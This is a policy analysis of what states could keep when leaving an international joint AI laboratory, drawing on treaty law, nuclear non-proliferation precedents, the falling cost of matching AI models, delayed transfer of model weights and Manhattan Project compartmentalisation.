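### The right to leave and to return

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) says that everyone may leave any country, including their own, and return to their own country. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) makes this binding on the states that have ratified it, which include the United States but not China. Article 12 of the Covenant allows a state to restrict departures by law when necessary for certain purposes, such as national security. It also forbids states from arbitrarily depriving anyone of the right to enter their own country.

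The United Nations committee that oversees the covenant interpreted the security exception narrowly in its General Comment 27 (1999), which requires a restriction to be necessary and proportionate in the individual case. The committee says a state would fail this test if it stopped someone from leaving the country merely because they held state secrets. The committee's interpretations carry a lot of weight but do not bind states as a court judgment would.

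The remaining members therefore could not lawfully keep a departing state's engineers from going home just because of what the engineers had learned, which would be the most direct way to stop know-how from leaving. They could still prosecute someone who had stolen files and stop those files at the border. If the departing state had ratified the covenant, it also could not lawfully stop its own experts from going abroad just to keep their knowledge at home.

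The departing state also has no general right to get its citizens back. It can order its officials home and dismiss those who refuse, but most researchers at a joint laboratory would probably be the laboratory's employees. They would still need the host state's permission to stay, because the covenant gives nobody a right to settle in a foreign country. The host state's visa rules could therefore determine how many people the departing state lost. If a visa were valid only while the person's government was a member, the host would be sending home the people it most wanted to keep.

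Members could address this in the treaty by promising residence for a fixed period, perhaps two years, to any employee whose state withdrew. The treaty would also need to guarantee that foreign staff could leave the host state. CISTEC notes that Chinese law already allows officials to stop a foreigner who is a suspect in a criminal case from leaving, and says this could apply to breaches of export controls. Without a guarantee, a host state with such a law could open an investigation on the day another member gave notice of withdrawal and keep that member's engineers in the country while it continued.

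## What treaty law lets the remaining members reclaim

If a joint laboratory's treaty did not say what a departing state must give back, the general law of treaties would apply and would give the remaining members very little. The main rule is Article 70 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980). Once a withdrawal takes effect, the departing state and the other members no longer have to carry out the treaty towards each other, but the withdrawal "does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation" that they created by carrying it out earlier.

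The departing state could stop paying contributions and admitting inspectors, and the laboratory could stop supplying computing time. If the laboratory had given the state a copy of the weights two years earlier, the state would still hold that copy lawfully. It would also still owe any contributions it had not paid while a member.

The rule could cost the remaining members money. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would buy equity in the organisation, and the United States would hold 52 per cent. Because the draft has no withdrawal clause, a departing member could argue that its shares were a right it had already acquired and that it should keep receiving profits. The organisation's ownership of the models and other intellectual property would survive too. The remaining members would have a legal claim if the departing state used the models, but that claim would be as hard to prove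 and enforce as one under a licence.

Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not reliably keep members in. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the Convention's rules for treaties without one. A state may leave if all the others consent, if the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In the last two cases, the state must give at least 12 months' notice.

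A state could also argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Finke's example is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. If other members objected, the Convention's procedure would give them 12 months to find a solution. Any party could then call in conciliators, who would have another 12 months to write a non-binding report.

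The Convention goes further when a treaty was never valid, for instance because one state tricked another into signing. A party can then require the others to restore, as far as possible, the position that would have existed without the treaty. Members might try this against a state that had joined only to collect the laboratory's methods. But they would have to prove the fraud, and even then they could not take back the methods.

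### Obligations that continue after exit

Article 70 applies only if the treaty does not provide otherwise, so members can agree on obligations that continue to bind a state after it leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty, an investment agreement from 1994, protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. Italy left at the start of 2016, and the British oil company Rockhopper brought a claim against it under the treaty in 2017.

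Investors can take such disputes to an arbitration panel and try to collect any award from the state's assets in other countries. Obligations that continue after a state leaves an AI treaty would need similar means of enforcement. The treaty would have to specify which duties continue and for how long, who checks compliance, and what the remaining members may do if the former member refuses to cooperate. A general promise to protect the laboratory's secrets would be much easier to agree on but almost impossible to enforce.

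Money is easier to recover than knowledge. Each member could place a deposit with an independent bank when it joined, and lose the deposit if it later left and refused inspections. The deposit would have to be very large to influence a rich state, and a poor state might not be able to afford it.

A state also remains responsible for any breaches it committed before leaving. Suppose it had secretly copied weights it was allowed to use only on the laboratory's machines. Under general international law it would have to put this right, or pay compensation if it could not. The remaining members would have no such claim over a copy they had given it freely, so restrictions on copying are worth having even if a state can break them.

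### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most of the world's countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and members cooperate on civilian nuclear technology. Governments have spent two decades discussing what a state should give up if it leaves. The treaty lets a member withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The state must give all the other members and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice that explains those events.

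North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would be out of the treaty the next day, saying it had already served the rest of its notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In 2009 the UN Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and return to the treaty (Nautilus Institute, *Full Text of UN Resolution 1874*). North Korea has not done so. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) still includes North Korea among the treaty's 191 parties and describes its withdrawal as legally contested.

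The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but has no rule for pausing one. An AI treaty should require a state that gives notice and then decides to stay to serve a full new notice period if it later chooses to leave. Otherwise a member could pause its notice near the end of the period, stay for several more years and then leave with almost no warning.

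The European Union's *Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005) proposed that the treaty's three-month notice period should start only when a state sends formal written notice, and that no other declaration could shorten it. It also proposed that a departing state stop using any nuclear materials, facilities, equipment and technologies it had acquired from other countries. The state would have to freeze the materials, facilities and equipment, then dismantle them or return them to the supplier under the control of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency.

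The ban on use in the European Union's paper covers technologies, which presumably include designs and know-how, but the requirement to freeze, dismantle or return does not. The European Union wanted to stop a former member from using what it had learned but proposed no way to take that knowledge back. Elsewhere, the paper would limit technologies developed for peaceful purposes to peaceful use and keep them under IAEA inspection after withdrawal.

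The European Union repeated several of these principles in a United Nations conference paper in 2007, but NPT members have not adopted them as a binding rule. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing “Vienna issues”* (2024), a paper by eleven mostly European countries, still listed discouraging withdrawal as a subject for the 2026 review conference. That conference ended in May without an agreed document, as the previous two had, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

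### Suppliers' rights of return

The Security Council took up part of the European proposal in Resolution 1887 (full text in United Nations, *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts*, 2009). The resolution encourages countries that export nuclear goods to insist on a right to reclaim their material and equipment if the buyer later ends its inspection agreement with the IAEA, or if the agency's board finds that the buyer has broken it. It also urges exporters to require that inspections of these goods continue even if the buyer ends its agreement.

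Both paragraphs are recommendations, so a supplier gets these rights only if it writes them into its agreement with the buyer. Neither paragraph covers knowledge. The resolution also urges governments to control "intangible transfers of technology", but such controls only prevent know-how from reaching another country and cannot recover it afterwards.

The right of return also covers plutonium or enriched uranium that the buyer has produced with the supplier's equipment. An AI treaty could similarly cover models that a departing state had fine-tuned from the laboratory's weights or trained on the answers of the laboratory's models. Without such a clause, the state could delete the original copy and keep an improved version. Deletion of these models would, however, be no easier to verify than deletion of the original.

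The nuclear rule that comes closest to controlling knowledge is in guidelines that the main exporting countries published in 1978. A country that received technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel kept the knowledge, but it had to accept inspections of any plant of the same type that it built during an agreed period. The supplier did not have to show that the buyer had copied its designs.

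Members of a joint laboratory could agree to something similar. For example, for five years after leaving, a state would have to let inspectors examine any training run above a certain size, whatever methods it used, so it could not avoid inspection by claiming that its own researchers had discovered the methods independently. But inspectors would also see work unrelated to the laboratory, which might discourage some states from joining. And if a former member refused to let inspectors in, the others would have to rely on sanctions, which have not brought North Korea back into the NPT.

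### Iran after the 2015 deal

Iran has stayed in the NPT, but its case shows how knowledge can outlast an agreement's physical limits. Under a 2015 deal with six major powers, Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and put about two thirds of its centrifuges into storage. The United States left the deal in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits and gained experience with more advanced centrifuges. A new deal could remove uranium and machines again, but Iran's engineers would keep that experience and could probably rebuild faster than the first time.

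Military force has a similar limitation. Scher and colleagues note that Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Bombs can destroy buildings and equipment, but the engineers who survive still know how to replace them.

Iran was also a main reason the 2026 review conference failed to reach agreement. One sentence in the draft document stated that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping language critical of Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected sites. Even if Iran had accepted the sentence on nuclear weapons, it would have restricted only how Iran used its knowledge.

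### What the AI drafts would take back

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. Its exit terms are far stricter than the NPT's. Article XV requires 12 months' notice. During that time, the departing state must help officials certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also place its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment under approved outside control, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues say these measures go beyond any they readily found in existing withdrawal clauses.

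Article XV does not mention model weights, research methods or staff. The requirement that a state be unable to run dangerous AI might cover weights indirectly, since a state needs chips to use them. But inspectors would have to find even small groups of chips, because a single machine with eight chips can run a model as strong as Kimi K3.

The omission matters less than it would in a joint laboratory, because members of this agreement would share few technical secrets. They could access models they had not trained only if the owner agreed. But the United States and China would learn a great deal about other members, because the agreement's technical body would pass everything it received to both governments, including monitoring data and inspection results. If either country left, it would keep detailed information about the other's computing facilities, and nothing in Article XV would require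 it to give that information back.

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, the draft's ban on dangerous research would stop binding a state once it had left. Scher and colleagues rely on a threat instead. Given credible evidence that the former member was working towards superintelligence, the others could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack them. The threat would be more convincing against a small country than against the United States or China. Those two would also be the first members of the council that oversees withdrawals, so either would help supervise its own exit.

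Finke recommends only four months' notice for withdrawing from an agreement that limits the computing power used to train a model. Finke considers a country outside the agreement that was far behind but has obtained enough chips to catch up, and is now building a data centre for them. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began could be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready. About 72 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

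A notice period of four months would suit a member that needed to leave quickly, while 12 months would give the others time to disable its chips. Under both proposals, the departing state must keep to the limits until its notice runs out, so a longer period restrains it for longer. In a joint laboratory, a longer period would also give the state more time to learn.

### What a state could copy during its notice period

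A withdrawal doesn't release any member from its obligations until it takes effect, so unless the treaty provided otherwise, the laboratory would have to keep sharing its methods with a member that had already announced its departure.

Suppose the member has 40 places at the laboratory and fills them with a new group every three months. It can also receive a billion tokens of answers a day from hosted models, and the laboratory releases a major new model every six months. The table compares what the member could gain during notice periods of four and 12 months.

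| Benefit | Four months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a model the size of Kimi K3, if the member can download it | Takes about 21 minutes | Takes about 21 minutes |
| Answers from hosted models | About 120 billion tokens | About 365 billion tokens |
| People who complete a posting | 40 | 160 |
| Major new models | One at most | Two |

Even the shortest notice period cannot protect files that a member can already download, because a careful government would copy them before giving notice. The length of the period matters more for benefits that take time to deliver, such as staff training and the laboratory's unfinished research.

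Access during the notice period could also give a state a reason to leave. In the earlier numerical example, staying was worth 60, leaving before the large transfer of methods was worth 35, and leaving just after it was worth 95. If the transfer was due in two months, the state could give four months' notice and receive the methods while it was still a member. Leaving would then be worth about 95, minus whatever the state lost by following the rules until it left. If giving notice stopped the transfer, leaving would be worth only 35, and the state would do better to stay.

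This is a good reason to suspend some access as soon as a state gives notice. In 2005, the European Union similarly wanted steps towards freezing nuclear equipment to begin once a state gave notice. Members of a joint laboratory would have to write the suspension into their treaty, because giving proper notice breaks no rule that would entitle the others to stop sharing.

Suspension has disadvantages. A government that expected to be suspended would have more reason to hide its plans to leave, and could wait until just after a transfer to give notice. A state might also be leaving for a good reason, for example because the host state had taken control of shared results. Cutting off the departing state immediately would punish it for objecting.

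Some states also decide to return after leaving. The Vienna Convention requires states that have suspended a treaty to avoid obstructing its resumption. A laboratory that had sent all of a state's researchers home and filled their posts with others would find it hard to take that state back as a full member.

A partial suspension would avoid some of these problems. On the day it received notice, the laboratory could stop new transfers of methods and weights, bulk downloads and new staff postings. It could let existing experiments finish and keep sending safety warnings. It could set aside the withheld material and hand it over if the state revoked its notice. The state's payments should be reduced during the suspension to reflect what it no longer receives.

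Researchers from the departing state who were already at the laboratory would be harder to deal with, because they could learn a lot from ordinary conversations with colleagues. The laboratory could move them to projects whose results it planned to publish, which would be fairer than dismissing them. Some might prefer to give up their ties to their government and stay on their original project.

The departing state's own duties, such as accepting inspections and limiting its training runs, should continue until the notice expires. Members could then choose a long notice period, perhaps a year, without giving the state another year of the laboratory's newest methods. If a country outside the agreement was catching up, as in Finke's example, a year might be too long for a member to wait. The treaty could let the other members vote to shorten the period, but they might refuse if they did not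 think the danger was real.

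## How fast retained knowledge ages, and the case for delayed transfer

If the remaining members cannot take back a model or a method, they can still hope that it soon goes out of date. AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so an old model becomes cheaper to match. The members could take advantage of this by sharing models and methods only after a delay, so that a state that left would take older ones with it.

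### How quickly an old model becomes cheap to match

Suppose the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of g every year. If the price of computing stays the same, t years after a state leaves, anyone can spend 1/g^t of the original training cost to match the model it kept.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that g is about six. They used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then measured how much ability rises with computing power within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe, and credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. At sixfold a year, matching the kept model after 18 months would cost about one fifteenth as much as the original. For a model that cost $500 million to train, that would be about $34 million, falling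 to about $2 million after three years.

The estimate is very rough. The Llama families gave such different results that the range runs from no fall to 50-fold a year. When Ho and colleagues looked only at the most efficient models of each period, their central estimate rose to ninefold. Scher and Thiergart cite an older estimate of threefold. They also note that the computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, which would turn a sixfold fall in computing into a nearly eightfold fall in cost.

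Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of using a model, as opposed to training one, fell 13-fold a year on average. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. At that average rate, the price falls to about one forty-seventh of its starting level in 18 months.

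Some of that fall has little to do with technology. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Prices fall 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the average lower, at five to ten times a year, and cites earlier research in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

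The table applies the formula to four rates. The lowest covers a world in which chips improve but training methods do not.

| Yearly fall | Cost after 6 months, per $100 | After 18 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (better chips only) | $88 | $67 | $46 |
| 3-fold (older estimate for training) | $58 | $19 | $3.70 |
| 6-fold (newer estimate for training) | $41 | $6.80 | $0.46 |
| 13-fold (price of using a model) | $28 | $2.10 | $0.05 |

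The training figures show what another government would need to spend to build a model as good as the departing state's. The 13-fold figure shows how quickly companies in the departing state could buy the same ability elsewhere, if anyone would sell it to them. A government that insisted on using the copy it kept could soon be paying far more for each answer than its neighbours.

Methods age in a similar way. If the laboratory keeps making training six times more efficient each year and a former member learns nothing new, a year after leaving the former member will need six times as much computing as the laboratory to train an equally capable model. In practice the gap would be smaller, because the former member would make its own discoveries and read what others published.

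### When an equal model becomes free

Outsiders do not need to train anything once a developer publishes the weights of an equally good model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the release of the first closed model to reach a given score and the release of each major open model's weights with the same score. Several leading open models were roughly two to six months behind at release.

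On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was as capable as the best closed models had been 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of ability, found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

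Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tested two of them in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for a more recent model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

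If a joint laboratory's model were as good as the best closed ones, a state that left with a new copy might therefore have a better model than any freely available one for two to seven months. If the laboratory were a few months behind, as a partnership of middle powers might well be, a freely available model could match the copy almost immediately.

The comparisons behind these lags use closed models that the public can buy, but the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released. The lags could also change. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), found that the gap between open and closed models reopened in 2025 after briefly closing in 2024. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to publish weights once open models become dangerous enough. If open releases stopped, a departing state's copy would stay exclusive for longer, and other governments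 would have to pay the training cost to match it.

### Where ageing gives little protection

The formula gives the cost of replacing a kept model, but the copy still works as well as it did on the day the state left, and for some jobs that is enough. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so further progress matters little. A state that wanted the laboratory's model mainly to translate documents might be content with it for years.

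Pilz and colleagues also explain why a leader can stay ahead while its old models become cheap. Better methods let more developers afford a given ability, and let the biggest spenders reach abilities nobody had before. The remaining members could therefore keep their lead over a former member if they kept investing. This would reassure a government worried about economic competition.

The ageing of retained knowledge would not reassure a state worried about a dangerous ability. A model that can break into a hospital's computers can still do so after better models exist, and by then more people have one like it. The danger falls only if defenders have used the time to repair their systems. For this reason, AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. Pilz and colleagues warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have such a large advantage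 that better models do not help defenders enough.

#### If the agreement slows progress

Kept weights also hold their value if everyone else stops improving. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would rest partly on loss, which measures how well a model that has not yet been post-trained predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

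A state that left with a model at the agreed limit would still have one of the best models in the world while the limit stood. Others might learn to build an equal model more efficiently, but nobody could lawfully build a better one. Because loss does not measure the effects of post-training, both the departing state and other developers could still use it to improve their models.

A limit on computing would have a weaker effect because, as Finke notes, methods and data would keep improving and models would get better with them. Ho and colleagues estimate that with training computing held fixed, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units a year to their scale, compared with a total gain of 0.55 at the frontier. A kept model would then age at roughly half the usual speed. If a treaty also banned research into better methods, as Scher and colleagues propose, only chips would improve,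 and matching the kept model after 18 months would still cost two thirds of the original price.

The ageing of what a departing state keeps would therefore help least in the agreements that focus most on danger. The case for not sharing weights in the first place would also be strongest in those agreements.

#### If the kept model does research

A model that can do AI research might become more valuable after exit, because the state could use it to build a successor. The best evidence on how much models speed up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an evaluation group with extensive access to the company, estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the previous year and that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the acceleration.

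Outsiders cannot check this properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR also describes much of that evidence as open to several interpretations. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share is below 50 per cent, because the company would also have given its faster researchers more computers for experiments.

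Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. Labour here includes work done by AI. If a kept model quadrupled a departing state's research labour, the state would progress about 2.1 times as fast with the same computing as before. If it lost half of its computing by leaving, it would still progress about 1.6 times as fast. If it lost nine tenths, it would progress at only about three quarters of its old speed.

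The exponents are one researcher's guess, but it seems right that a state would get much less from a retained model that does research if it had no computers to test the model's ideas. The remaining members would also have newer models doing research for them, so the state that left could speed up its own research and still fall further behind.

### How delayed transfer would work

In the simplest form of delayed transfer, the laboratory gives members its previous model each time it finishes a new one, so the delay depends on how often it produces new models. A fixed delay, such as six months after the laboratory finishes each method or model, is more predictable. The laboratory could also shorten the delay for members with a good record, for example from 12 months for new members to one month after several years of clean inspections.

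The next table shows how a six-month delay would affect a member that trains its own models using the laboratory's methods. It gives the computing the member would need as a multiple of what the laboratory would need for the same ability, assuming that methods improve sixfold a year and the member discovers nothing itself.

| | No delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal member, at any time | 1 | 2.4 |
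| Leaver, on the day of exit | 1 | 2.4 |
| Leaver, one year later | 6 | 15 |
| Leaver, two years later | 36 | 88 |

On the day of exit, the delay has set the leaver and the loyal member back equally. Their positions differ only afterwards, because the loyal member keeps receiving methods and stays 2.4 times behind, while the leaver receives no more. The leaver also gives up six months of research that the laboratory has already finished. A careful government would have copied that research before giving notice if there had been no delay, but under the delay the laboratory still holds it and can stop the transfer when the notice arrives.

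Delaying transfer withholds more value from loyal members than from those that leave, because most members are loyal at any given time. The package of methods in the earlier example was worth 40. If its value falls as fast as the cost of matching it, the package would be worth about 16 after six months. In a laboratory with ten members, one of which leaves on receiving the package, the delay would deprive that state of about 24 in value and the nine that stay of about 216 in total.

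Delaying the transfer also weakens the reason to be a member. In that example, staying was worth 60 before the transfer and leaving was worth 35. If the package arrived six months late, staying would be worth only 36, barely more than leaving beforehand. The value of leaving just after the delivery would fall from 95 to 59, because the state would take away 24 less in knowledge and its independent programme would gain 12 less from that knowledge. Leaving then would still be the best choice, but its advantage over staying would shrink from 35 to 23. A long delay on everything would give members little to lose by leaving, so the laboratory would have to offer something else in the meantime, such as computing time or hosted access to the newest model.

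#### Choosing the length

The lag between open and closed models limits how long the transfer of model weights can usefully be delayed. Going by the 93-day gap in Raschka's comparison, a member that receives a frontier model after six months could by then match it with a free model. Neither members that leave nor those that stay would then have anything exclusive. Members might still prefer the laboratory's model because they know how it was trained and do not have to trust a foreign company. But the delay would have to be closer to one month than six for the copy to be more capable than a free model, unless the laboratory was well ahead of every company.

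Hacking ability is a partial exception. Open models are four to seven months behind in hacking, so a six-month delay could expire about when the ability became public anyway. A laboratory might reasonably use a short delay for most models and a longer one for those with dangerous skills.

A treaty should also avoid permanently fixing the delay in months. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. A six-month delay amounts to about 3 points at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one, which is close to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Members that had agreed to be slightly behind could end up far behind under the same rules. If progress stopped, the delayed model would be as good as the newest and the delay would protect nothing.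 Members could instead tie the delay to the gap in ability and review it every year.

Shortening the delay for members with a good record would work best against a state that joined only to collect the laboratory's methods. If that state left while its delay was still 12 months, it would need six times the laboratory's computing to match its results. Once the delay had fallen to one month, it would need only about 16 per cent more. But this means the oldest and most trusted members could take the most with them. The laboratory could lengthen the delay again after a breach, but independent inspectors would have to decide what counted as one, or the host state could use the rule against any member it disagreed with.

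### Earlier cases of second-best technology

Governments have often kept the best version of a technology and given others a worse one. The Soviet Union sold other countries, including its Warsaw Pact allies, T-72 tanks with weaker armour than its own T-72s had. This limited how much of its newest technology an enemy could get if a buyer changed sides or lost a tank, but it also left loyal allies with weaker tanks.

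The approach fails when buyers can get something better. In 1980 the Carter administration invited American companies to develop an export fighter less capable than the newest American ones. Northrop spent more than $1 billion on its F-20. The US government then let more countries buy the superior F-16, foreign air forces chose it, and Northrop cancelled the F-20 in 1986. A joint laboratory that offered a six-month-old model would face similar competition from companies selling newer ones.

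The United States also used to degrade the GPS satellite navigation signal that civilians received. This policy, called selective availability, could make civilian position readings wrong by about 100 metres, while the armed forces used a more accurate encrypted signal. Engineers got round it with ground stations at known positions, which measured the error in the signal and broadcast corrections to nearby receivers. By the late 1990s the United States Coast Guard was running a network of these stations while the government was still degrading the signal.

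President Clinton ended the policy in May 2000. By then American officials had shown that they could deny the signal in a particular region when security required it, so they no longer needed to degrade it for everyone. The European Union still built its own system, Galileo, partly because it did not want to depend on satellites that the American military controlled.

A fixed delay need not cause resentment if it serves a purpose that users accept. Astronomers who win observing time on the James Webb Space Telescope normally have the data to themselves for up to a year, after which anyone can download it. The delay rewards the people who planned the observations, and everyone knows when it will end. A delay imposed because other members might be disloyal would be harder to accept.

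### Costs and possible remedies

Old tools would make members less productive. Abecassis and colleagues argue that using models behind the frontier makes a country's whole economy less efficient, and that the leading states can invest their gains in getting further ahead. They argue for a partnership because it would let members escape this position. In their comparison of the alternatives, a state that imports closed models is already several months behind the frontier, and one that adopts open models is more than six months behind. A laboratory with a six-month delay would leave members in much the same position and cost far more.

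Members in that position would have a reason to build their own models, as the European Union built its own satellite navigation system. The attempt might fail, since few can afford a frontier programme alone. Even so, it would draw researchers and money away from the laboratory, and those members would need the laboratory less each year. Hosted access to the newest model would solve the problem of old tools, but members might still fear being cut off. A member could keep its older copy as a reserve in case the others ended the service, and a model six months behind might be good enough for that purpose.

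Safety repairs could also arrive late. If the laboratory discovered that its models could be tricked into revealing private data, members might keep running a previous version with the same fault for another six months. The laboratory could avoid this by exempting safety fixes from the delay, but that would take extra work, because a fix for the newest model might not work on the old one and the laboratory would have to maintain both.

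The timing of a software fix matters too, because its contents can reveal the fault. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, according to the organisation's *Open-weight models* page. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. The study concerned ordinary software, but the programs a joint laboratory uses to run its models would be open to the same kind of attack. The laboratory should therefore send urgent fixes to every member at once, and describe the fault publicly only after they have installed them. It could also warn any former member still running the old programs.

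A delay could also favor the host state, whose officials and companies would be close to the newest models while other members waited. One remedy is to apply the same delay to every government, including the host's, and let only the laboratory's own staff use the newest models until the delay ends. Other members would need a way to check this, since the host would control the buildings and could secretly give its own agencies early access. If they suspected that it had, the delay would look to them like a way to keep them behind.

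The delay would also be much easier to enforce for files than for methods. A joint laboratory can refuse to send a model for six months, but its researchers learn about new methods on the day their colleagues try them, and can describe them to their home state by telephone. The Soviet Union could move Gernot Zippe to other work before letting him leave, but a joint laboratory cannot do that to its whole staff and still carry out research. To delay methods as well as models, it would have to control what each researcher learns.

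## Dividing the work so that no member learns the whole

A laboratory can try to control what its researchers learn through compartmentalisation, giving each person or member state only the knowledge its task requires. It can divide knowledge by person, so that a researcher sees only the files for one task; by member state, so that one country's staff prepare training data and another's run tests; or by stage of work, so that the people who prepare the data do not learn how their colleagues train the model.

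Dividing the work among individuals protects mainly against a spy or a defector. If a member has researchers in every group, its government can put the pieces together when they come home. To limit what a state keeps after leaving, the laboratory has to exclude all of that state's people from some of the work.

### The Manhattan Project's rules

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb programme from 1942, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes the rules. Employees could have only the classified information their jobs required. They worked in small teams and could not discuss other teams' work. The project split up factory blueprints so that nobody could learn much from one part, and bought raw materials from several suppliers to hide what the materials were for.

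Groves also kept whole laboratories apart. In June 1943 he agreed with the scientific leaders of the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories on what the two could share. They could exchange only information that would help both, and only through people named in the agreement. For the most sensitive matters, Los Alamos director Robert Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to travel to Chicago.

Los Alamos was more open internally. According to the Nuclear Museum, Oppenheimer insisted that its scientists needed weekly meetings to solve difficult problems. Soviet spies, including Klaus Fuchs, got their most useful information there. The openness may have helped them, but Los Alamos also had the secrets they most wanted.

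### What the rules cost

Groves believed that compartmentalisation made people more efficient because it kept them to their own jobs. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had made them less efficient. He said the project failed to realise early on that it could produce enough uranium for bombs because the facts that pointed to this were in different compartments, and that "we could have had it eighteen months earlier."

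That figure is Szilard's guess about what would have happened under other rules, and he was among the policy's fiercest critics. James Franck, another physicist on the project, is a more persuasive witness because he accepted that the Army had to be strict. He still thought secrecy had wasted talent and time, but did not estimate how much.

The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that most of the staff learning to purify uranium at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee did not know what it was for. When Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos, he saw workers moving a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material in the same way. The Army had assumed that the plant would never hold enough uranium to be dangerous, because it did not know that much smaller amounts could be dangerous in water.

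Feynman inspected the plant and found large numbers of boxes stored on both sides of the same wall. Each room might have looked acceptable to someone who saw only that room. An officer wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics, but Feynman replied that they could not follow the rules unless they understood them. The officer gave way, and the staff began making their own calculations and redesigning the plant.

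Feynman also described the soldiers who ran punched-card calculating machines at Los Alamos without being told what the numbers meant. After he got permission to explain, he recalled, they worked at night, invented better methods and solved nine problems in three months, compared with three in the previous nine months.

Archer (2021) confirms in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* that output rose sharply, from less than one problem a month to 12 in four months. But much of the gain came from using machines that had been idle. The soldiers put each problem on cards of a different colour and ran up to three problems at once, which alone could have tripled output. Feynman's figures imply a ninefold rise, which would leave another threefold increase to explain.

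The group had also received better machines in November 1944, and Feynman had replaced a distracted supervisor in January 1945. The soldiers thought of the coloured cards themselves. Knowing why the work mattered may have made them try harder, but they could have noticed idle machines without knowing about the bomb.

The people who did calculations by hand, many of them women, are a partial comparison. Lewis (2021) notes in *Trinity by the Numbers* that nobody gave them the same explanation. But in a race in April 1944, they kept up with the machines for about two days, until they tired. People can evidently work fast without knowing the purpose of the work, at least for a short time and on a well-defined task.

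Feynman told both stories some 30 years later, and both reflect well on him, so the computing story is weak evidence that secrecy slowed the work ninefold. The Oak Ridge story is more useful because it explains how the danger arose. The people working in the plant did not know the physics, and those who did had never seen the plant.

### Measuring the effect of secrecy

Patents provide better evidence on research in general. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, about one in every 25 applications. It withheld the patents, and inventors who disclosed their work risked prison. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies the effects of these orders, excluding patents from the Manhattan Project.

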